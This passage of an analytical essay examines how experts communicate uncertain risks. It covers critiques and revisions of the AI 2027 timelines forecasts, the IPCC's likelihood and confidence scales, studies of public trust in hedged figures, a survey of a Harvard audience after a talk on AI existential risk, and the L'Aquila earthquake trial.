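The dates came with a mathematical model, which a critic who writes as titotal criticized in detail. One disputed assumption was that each doubling in the length of task AI can do takes less time than the last. If the next doubling takes four and a half months and each one after it takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The forecast then hardly depends on the length of task AI can do today, which is supposed to be the model's starting point. In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project dropped one of its arguments for accelerating growth and admitted that a graph it had circulated did not represent the model's typical results. It still thought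 people should use the model because they have to make decisions that depend on the date, such as whether to go to law school. That is fair, but a rough guess would be enough for that decision, and a seriously flawed model makes a rough guess look more exact than it is.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to 75%, and then to between 70% and 90%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted amount. A reply on the same page pointed out that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. By Todd's figures, the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning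 about $65 billion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also revised their forecasts several times. The table shows their median dates for the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
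| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The *Guardian* reported the January figures under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was, and that some had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. It accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

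The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April revision to faster progress in coding than they had expected. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had three ways of estimating the date that gave similar answers, and were somewhat more confident. Their ranges were still very wide. Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of an automated coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving only after October 2070.

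Three months later, the forecasters were surprised again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that it would choose over the best human researchers.

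They deserve credit for publishing the 4%. But the April, August and November revisions all went in the same direction, and Carlsmith's rule is that forecasters who can predict their next revision should make it now, so they may have been correcting too slowly. They may also have overcorrected in November, since so much of that change rests on one report. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2 and much less remarkable.

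Lifland and colleagues used the new dates to call for an urgent pause or slowdown, and added that companies are not on track to make such a system safe. The case for a pause depends at least as much on this claim about safety as on the dates, and none of the predictions they have scored so far tests it.

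## The climate panel's likelihood scale and how readers take it

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish exact percentages and dates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, mostly states likelihoods in words, each tied to a range of probabilities. It also rates the quality of the evidence on a second scale, and public statements of p(doom) almost always lack such a rating.

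### Likelihood and confidence

The rules are in a four-page document by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The likelihood scale has seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
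| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most informative wording.

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence. No formula turns the two grades into a confidence level, so authors must judge the level and explain their reasoning in the text. Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that confidence is not a probability. "Low confidence" means that the support for a finding is weak, even if the finding is that something is very likely.

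A likelihood term on its own implies high or very high confidence. If confidence is lower, the authors have to say so. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should write only "limited evidence, low agreement", without a probability or confidence level. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

Some of the rules are meant to counter the authors' own errors. Groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, so each member should write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Experts also tend to underestimate model uncertainty, the chance that their whole picture of a system is incomplete, as the designers of Castle Bravo did.

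### How one finding got its wording

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2013 the panel wrote that it was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence), and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence). "Extremely unlikely" is an extra term the panel uses for a probability of 0–5%.

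The panel used several kinds of evidence, including measurements of recent warming, climate models and traces of climates in the distant past. In 2007 it had put the likely range at 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. New studies of the measured warming then pointed to lower values, so the panel lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C. It gave no best estimate because the different kinds of evidence pointed to different values for the middle of the range. It was less sure about the top, since the evidence rules out very high values less firmly than very low ones, and it marked this with "medium confidence".

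The panel's high confidence in the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C is consistent with its medium confidence that a value above 6°C is very unlikely. High confidence that the range has at least a 66% chance of being right implies equally high confidence that the chance of a value above 6°C is at most about a third. "Very unlikely" is a stronger claim, because it puts that chance at no more than 10%, and the evidence supported it less firmly. A single percentage could not have conveyed this difference in confidence.

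In 2021, with more evidence, the panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave a best estimate of 3°C again.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that critics have found the panel's authors applying its confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently, and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors and found that the probability ranges they gave for the likelihood terms only partly matched the official ones. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel calculates its likelihoods with two schools of statistics that define probability differently. Dethier therefore argues that a likelihood term expresses only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. If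 so, readers cannot simply take "very likely" to mean that they should be at least 90% confident in the claim.

### A high estimate on thin evidence

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is high for such an outcome. On the panel's scales, the evidence for it would count as limited and the agreement as low, so authors who followed the rules would publish no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve. But suppose an official must decide now whether to pay for a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. The official couldn't tell from "limited evidence, low agreement" whether the risk is that high, and would have to guess a number, probably a worse one than Hubinger's.

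The finding about 6°C suggests that it is better to state the estimate and its weak support together, as in "more than 10%, with low confidence, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree".

The second half of that sentence matters because two people can both say 10% but differ in how much they expect further research to change their estimates. Suppose one expects still to be close to 10% after another year of research. The other sees a two-thirds chance of ending up at 1% and a one-third chance of ending up at 28%, which also averages 10%. If they must decide today, they should make the same choice. The precaution used earlier costs 1 unit and saves 25 times the probability, so both gain 1.5 units on average by taking it. But if the second person can safely wait for the research, they will take the precaution only if their estimate rises to 28%, and will gain 2 units on average.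 The research is therefore worth up to half a unit to them and almost nothing to the first person. Low confidence is a reason to pay for research, and to wait for it if waiting is safe, but not to treat the 10% as smaller.

Listeners may take "I have low confidence in my 10%" to mean "I don't really believe it". The panel has to remind its own authors that confidence is not a probability, and a television audience doesn't get that reminder. A speaker would do better to avoid the technical term and say, "My best guess is above 10%, but it could change a lot as we learn more."

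Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to judge separately how likely the cause and the effect are when a finding has the form "if this happens, that will follow". They think this is especially useful when the effect would be grave and nearly certain to follow, but the cause may not happen. Yudkowsky and Soares put their warning in this form, but much of the public argument about p(doom) combines the two probabilities into one.

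### What readers make of "very likely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the panel means them. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, such as one that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought its authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term, and one of these groups saw narrower ranges than the panel's.

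| Term (and the panel's meaning) | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 86% | 90% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader was only slightly wrong about "very likely", but a quarter of readers took it to mean less than 70%. The typical reader was much further off on "very unlikely", taking it to mean one chance in three. Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of answers outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%, while access to the table helped much less.

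Some of the errors may come from how the sentences were worded. Budescu and colleagues reworded four of the sentences to have enough examples of each term, which produced double negatives such as "It is very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue to become more frequent." Many people would find that hard to follow, but the team found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

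*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study with similar results, based on almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that an average of 27% of answers fell within the panel's ranges when participants had only a link to the table, and 40% did when the numbers appeared in the sentence. Participants opened the table about one time in eight.

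Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports from Budescu's research that the public's average reading of "very likely" was 62%, and of "very unlikely" 41%. These figures look far worse than the medians from Illinois. Averages exaggerate this kind of error, because a careless reader of "very likely" can guess 80 points too low but only a few points too high. If 70% of readers answer 90% and the other 30% pick numbers at random, the average is 78%, even though most readers understood the term correctly. So the research shows that many people misread the terms, but not that a typical reader takes "very likely" to mean 62%.

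Putting numbers beside the words works outside climate science too. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, which use similar terms with ranges that don't overlap. On average, readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the words. A separate table, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, made little difference.

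Budescu wants the panel to print numbers with every term and to narrow the range where the evidence allows. He also wants it to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage, with "likely" at perhaps 60–85%. Printing the numbers would add only a few characters per sentence, but redefining the terms would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. The panel called human responsibility for recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and readers can follow that progress only if the terms keep their meanings.

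When the International AI Safety Report uses a word such as "plausible" without a number, readers will assign it very different probabilities. Asking a chatbot to translate between words and numbers does not solve this problem. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine language models choose among the panel's seven terms to describe simulated forecasts. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but their choice of words did not reliably follow the size of the probability.

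### Calling a 10% risk "unlikely"

The panel describes a risk between 10% and 33% as "unlikely". Someone who shares Hubinger's view and puts the risk at 15% could therefore truthfully say, "AI is unlikely to kill everyone within ten years." Most listeners would take that as reassurance.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues studied this effect in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). In one experiment, 481 British residents read a forecast that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups took the probability to be about 20%. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the outcome would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Those who read "unlikely" were also more likely to think that the scientist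 disagreed with colleagues (48%, compared with 22%).

The choice of phrase may also affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a computer game, in which players were less willing to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". In another of their own experiments, however, the wording made no difference to how worried people were about global warming. Like "a small probability", a plain numerical range of 10–33% drew attention to what might happen and suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did, which is another argument for giving the number.

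### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Many scientists fear that the public will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read short news items about topics such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

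The table shows the combined effects, measured in standard deviations, compared with people who read the figure alone:

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal hedge | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If trust follows a bell curve, about 56% of people who saw no range would trust the number more than the average person who saw one. The share would be 50% if there were no effect, and it is about 71% for the verbal hedge. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source.

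The hedge probably did worse because it gave people less information. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of any size, so it is reasonable to trust the figure less. The format of the numbers may also matter. In one experiment, "±99,000" lowered trust in an unemployment figure by about a third of a standard deviation, while a range printed beside the same figure did not lower it. In the next experiment, "±" had no such effect. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but only because readers did not notice that it expressed any doubt.

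The team then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result from 10,519 people who read Covid-19 statistics. Giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

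All these figures describe the past or present, and official statisticians produced them by counting or measuring. A forecast of extinction is a judgement about something that has never happened, and an honest range might run from 1% to 50%. Research on forecasts is less encouraging. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on pandemic forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down won more support at first, but that gain could shrink when scientists revised their projections, and trust could even end up lower than before.

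AI researchers should take the second result seriously because their estimates change often. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved by about two years within eight months. A speaker who has told the public to expect such changes can revise an estimate without seeming to back down.

Other experiments found that expressing doubt can increase trust. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes one in which students read news articles about cancer research. They rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy when the scientist who had done the study pointed out its limitations, and they did not rate the scientist as less expert. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) found across several experiments that people trust a scientist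 more, and believe the research more, when the scientist is described as willing to admit the limits of their knowledge. The effect may be weaker in real life, where scientists have to make the admission themselves, sometimes awkwardly in an interview.

Admitting a mistake seems to help too. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults about scientists whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce. The scientists' reputations depended more on how they responded than on whether they had been right. This suggests that Hinton did himself little harm by calling his radiology forecast a bad prediction. But people may be less forgiving of a mistaken public warning, because it may make them lose money or sleep, while a failed laboratory result does them no harm.

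*Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, sums up earlier research in which admitting uncertainty sometimes increased doubt and sometimes increased trust. People may take the admission as a sign of honesty or of incompetence. The paper also cites evidence that people distrust claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty.

Open disagreement between experts reduces trust in a scientist more than the scientist's own doubts do. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which participants trusted a scientist 0.39 standard deviations less when the critic was an expert in the same subject than when the critic's expertise lay elsewhere. They trusted the scientist more when the critic had a vested interest, but only by 0.15 standard deviations. On these figures,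 dissent from LeCun should hurt Hinton's credibility more than dissent from Huang, and careful wording can do little to prevent this.

These studies support giving a number with a range and the reason for the uncertainty, rather than vague hedges. They do not show how the public would react to a range as wide as an honest forecast of extinction would require.

### Erring on the side of least drama

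Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that caution can also distort a message, because it tends to make climate scientists understate the danger. Scientists value restraint and dispassion, and dramatic claims attract more criticism, so they demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims than for mild ones. One of the paper's main examples is sea level. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because it did not think it could calculate this. The panel stated the omission openly, but many people remembered only the 59 centimetres. By 2013 it could include an estimate of the ice flow, and the top of the range rose to 82 centimetres.

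These scientists guard more carefully against false alarms than against understating a danger. A scientist who raises a false alarm is blamed personally, but when a whole profession understates a danger, no one in particular is blamed.

The panel has also overstated a risk. Its 2007 report said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound research behind it. The panel withdrew the claim in 2010, after months of damaging publicity. An outside review of the panel followed that year, and Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their rules partly in response to it. A few examples on each side cannot show whether a profession's projections tend to be too high or too low. That requires checking how all its past projections turned out.

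The same question is open for AI. Coxon describes insiders who understate their fears, which would be an example of erring on the side of least drama, while Narayanan and Kapoor suspect exaggeration.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists must tell the whole truth, including all their doubts. But as people who want to prevent harm, he said, they also need public attention, and to get it they have to offer frightening scenarios, make simple, dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He said everyone has to find their own balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics often quoted the passage without that last sentence, as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose.

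The critics were unfair to Schneider, but he had put the choice badly. If scientists must balance honesty against effectiveness, they will sometimes have to give up some honesty. To avoid this, he later recommended saying something short and vivid in an interview and backing it up with longer articles and books that contain all the caveats. He also helped write the panel's first guidance on uncertainty, in 2000. Hubinger's post had the short statement but lacked a longer document explaining his figure.

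The philosopher Stephen John doubts that scientists should always be fully open. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he argues that many people wrongly imagine that good scientists follow strict rules and always agree. If they see the arguments and judgement calls behind a sound result, they may conclude that it is unsound. He has in mind the emails that hackers took from British climate researchers in 2009, which damaged public trust although inquiries cleared the researchers of misconduct.

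John also argues, in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), that scientists addressing the public should assert only what meets a high, fixed standard of evidence. A public audience includes people with very different values, so a scientist cannot adjust the standard to suit them all. If the standard is high enough, even the most demanding listener can rely on what scientists say. A private hunch, however sincere, does not meet it, so by John's rule Hubinger should not have posted his number, at least not with the authority of his position.

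The experiments on trust count against the broadest version of John's worry, since people who saw a range trusted the source as much as before. They support a narrower version, because seeing experts disagree does lower trust. But secrecy also does harm when it fails, and the emails were so damaging partly because they seemed to reveal something hidden.

John's fixed standard works well for a claim such as "this chemical causes cancer", where scientists can wait for enough evidence, but badly for a danger that may give no second chance. Strong evidence that AI can kill everyone might arrive too late to be of use, and if the danger is real, a rule that keeps scientists silent until then will almost certainly stop them from warning people in time. Scientists can respect most of what John wants by labelling such a claim as their own estimate. Saying "My own guess is 10%, and many of my colleagues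 would say 1%" relies much less on the authority of science than saying "There is a 10% chance".

### An audience at Harvard

Most of this research concerns climate, health or official statistics. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how a warning about AI affected an audience. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

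Listeners answered the same anonymous questions before and after. In the main one, they estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies keep developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, each with a verbal label, such as "5–20% (unlikely)". About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

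| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 61% of people did not change their answer. They were already very worried before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, had a median of 5%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

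Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are not typical, that half the audience is missing from the results, and that listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The ranges are also coarse, so a move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points. The "expert" result comes from two people. One of the study's two researchers also gave the talk, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

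Listeners also became more confident in their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and it rose by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and not merely becoming confused. They may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern. An hour's discussion gave newcomers no new data about AI, and Soares is nearly certain of his conclusion while most experts are not. A newcomer who learned how widely experts disagree might reasonably have become less confident.

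Everyone heard the same talk, so the survey cannot show whether Soares would have persuaded more people or fewer by expressing more doubt. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning listeners to hear the same warning as a flat statement, a single percentage, or a percentage with a range and the reasons for doubting it. They could ask listeners how convinced they are, then ask again some months later, after the speaker has revised the estimate.

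## The L'Aquila earthquake and false reassurance

Unlike Soares, who wanted his audience to worry more, officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila wanted to calm an already frightened public in 2009. Six days after they reassured people, an earthquake killed 309. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The charge was about how the seven had assessed the risk and what they had told the public, though scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes.

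### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Small earthquakes around L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy, became more frequent in January 2009. According to *Memoria del P.M.*, the L'Aquila prosecutors' brief to the court, there were 69 in the L'Aquila district that month, 78 in February and 100 in March. Seismologists call such a cluster a swarm if no single shock stands out. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, measured radon gas with detectors he had designed and predicted larger earthquakes. The media spread his predictions and some residents left their towns, but at least two were false alarms.

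On March 30, a tremor of about magnitude 4 shook L'Aquila. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting there for the next day of the department's scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission. The department announced that the meeting would give the people of Abruzzo all the information scientists had. In a wiretapped phone call, Bertolaso described it to a local official as "more of a media operation" and said, "we want to reassure the public." As Jordan (2013) recounts in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Bertolaso also told the official that the experts would say a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake.

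The meeting lasted about an hour. Before it began, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, gave a television interview. He said there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because energy was being released continuously. When the interviewer suggested a glass of local wine, he recommended a Montepulciano.

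Shortly before 11 p.m. on April 5, another strong tremor shook L'Aquila. People in this part of Italy often spend the night outdoors after a tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed it with his wife and nine-year-old daughter, remembered hearing that each shock made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay in their apartment. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down and killed his wife and daughter.

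### What the experts said

The minutes of the meeting are more cautious than the interview. *Prevedere i terremoti* (Grandori and Guagenti, 2009) and the news site Blitz Quotidiano both quote them. The table compares the minutes with what De Bernardinis and the mayor said on television.

| Speaker | Setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute | Meeting | A shock like that of 1703 is improbable in the short term, but nobody can rule it out absolutely |
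| Claudio Eva, geophysicist | Meeting | L'Aquila is in a seismic zone, so nobody can say there will be no earthquakes |
| Giulio Selvaggi, head of the national earthquake centre | Meeting | Smaller shocks came before some recent earthquakes, but many sequences led to nothing |
| Franco Barberi, volcanologist and chair | Meeting | There is no reason to consider a series of small shocks a precursor of a strong one |
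| Bernardo De Bernardinis | Television, before the meeting | There is no danger, and the situation is favourable |
| Massimo Cialente, mayor | Television, after the meeting | Nobody can predict how the swarm will develop, but there should be no risk to the structure of buildings |

None of these experts told the meeting there was no danger. De Bernardinis could not have been summarising their conclusions, since he said in the same interview that the scientists had not yet assessed the swarm. But a viewer who heard about the meeting and the interview on the same evening could easily have thought he was.

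His argument about energy was also wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The March 30 shock measured 4.4 and the main earthquake 6.3 on the same scale, so it would take about 700 shocks like the first to release as much energy as the second. Small earthquakes can also trigger others, so a swarm is a reason for more concern.

The minutes are imperfect evidence. Boschi said that De Bernardinis suddenly ended the meeting before anyone had agreed on conclusions or drawn up minutes, according to an account quoted in a document of Italy's Chamber of Deputies. A government lawyer told the court that the participants wrote and signed the minutes only after the earthquake, when they had a motive to record every doubt they had expressed.

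Even as recorded, the experts' statements were not good enough. Grandori and Guagenti, two retired professors from Milan, object that small shocks are a real precursor, though usually a false alarm, and that Selvaggi practically said so himself. They also point out that Boschi had co-written a 1995 paper that ranked the L'Aquila area first among 20 Italian regions for the probability of a strong earthquake by 2015. Nobody seems to have discussed this ranking at the meeting. Boschi's comparison with the 1703 earthquake, one of the worst in the city's history, also did not address how likely a smaller but still deadly one was.

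After the meeting, Barberi told a television reporter that anyone who claimed they could predict earthquakes was talking nonsense and frightening people. He did not mention that the risk had risen.

### A low risk, but a hundred times higher than usual

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. Nobody has a reliable method of short-term prediction. Forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster, and a later shock in a cluster is occasionally much larger than the earlier ones.

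In the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, a violent earthquake follows about 2 in every 100 moderate shocks. Grandori and Guagenti report similar rates for two other Italian regions and for southern California, and assume roughly the same rate holds for L'Aquila. In a random week, the chance is about a hundred times lower. Jordan's estimate is somewhat lower than theirs. He thinks the seismic activity raised the probability by a factor of perhaps as much as 100, but that a false alarm was still more than 100 times as likely as a miss, which implies a probability below 1%.

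Suppose a family lives in a weak building and each member has a 10% chance of dying if a violent earthquake strikes. In an ordinary week, the chance of such an earthquake is 0.02%, so each person's risk of death is 1 in 50,000. If a shock raises the chance of an earthquake to 2%, the risk of death rises to 1 in 500. Few people would sleep in a car to avoid the first risk, but many would to avoid the second.

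True statements helped create a false impression. "We cannot predict it" did not justify an all-clear, because "there will be no earthquake" is also a prediction. "A large one is unlikely" was true at a probability of 2%, but it would have been equally true at 0.02%, so residents could not learn from it that the risk had risen. Jordan thinks Giuliani's predictions distracted the authorities into answering whether a larger earthquake was coming, when they should have explained the increased risk and advised people how to prepare. Because the authorities wanted to calm people, their answer came across as a no.

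Californian experts faced a similar problem in the same month. After an earthquake swarm near the San Andreas fault, an official council met within hours and put the chance of a major earthquake at 1 to 5% over the next several days, compared with the usual 0.003% or so a day. No major earthquake came, and the council had not predicted one. The Californian system had its own flaws, since the estimate took a day to reach the emergency agency's local offices and the state issued no formal public advisory.

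### Whether an alarm was worthwhile

Even a correct forecast might not have justified evacuating L'Aquila. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) combined the earthquake probabilities with the expected losses and the cost of moving people, and found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. It recommends concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. The deaths in L'Aquila support this advice. An engineer working for the prosecution found that 135 of the first 305 known victims died in 15 reinforced-concrete buildings, about 1% of the buildings of that type.

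Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b-values*, reached a different answer by including changes in the b-value, which describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. At the usual value of about 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Before the L'Aquila earthquake the b-value fell, meaning that larger shocks became more common relative to small ones. Gulia and colleagues calculate that this raised the probability of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake another fiftyfold, enough to justify a short evacuation. But they made this calculation knowing that the earthquake had happened. To show that the signal is useful, researchers would have to test how often the b-value falls without a large earthquake following.

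Grandori and Guagenti think a false alert would have done almost no harm, because people were already anxious and sleeping badly. They probably underrate the harm, since by their own figures 49 out of 50 such alerts would be false, and people would gradually stop listening. But officials had options between evacuation and reassurance. They could have explained the increase calmly, chosen assembly points, planned how to move hospital patients and advised people to leave damaged houses. Such measures are justified at a much lower risk than an evacuation is. Grandori and Guagenti find it inexplicable that the authorities discouraged the precautions residents were already taking. In 1920 many people in Garfagnana slept outdoors after a tremor, and a magnitude 6.4 earthquake the next day killed relatively few of them.

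### The trial

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They said the group's risk assessment was approximate, generic and ineffective, and accused its members of giving the authorities and the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake.

More than 5,000 researchers signed a petition supporting the accused, and several scientific societies wrote to Italy's president. The head of the Seismological Society of America objected to prosecuting scientists "for failing to achieve an earthquake prediction, which is presently impossible". That was true but did not answer the charge. Jordan understood the charge and still opposed the trial, because the accused had tried in good faith to protect people in a chaotic situation. The defence also argued, among other things, that an earthquake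 is nobody's fault. The prosecutors acknowledged that one man's statements on television did not necessarily express the others' views.

On October 22, 2012, Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that he also permanently banned them from public service and ordered them to pay €7.8 million to the city and to the families of 29 victims. According to *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the court found that the defendants' information was the main, if not the only, reason these victims stayed at home. It is difficult to establish why people who died had stayed at home, but survivors' accounts of what their relatives had said and usually did were relevant evidence.

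An appeal court acquitted the six scientists on November 10, 2014. It partly upheld the case against De Bernardinis but reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term (Mackinnon, AFP, 2014). Residents outside the court shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015 (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

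The verdicts broadly fit the recorded statements. Vittorini stayed inside because he believed that tremors make a large earthquake less likely, a claim that De Bernardinis, not the seismologists, had made on television. The acquittals do not show that the scientists communicated well, since communicating badly is not necessarily a crime.

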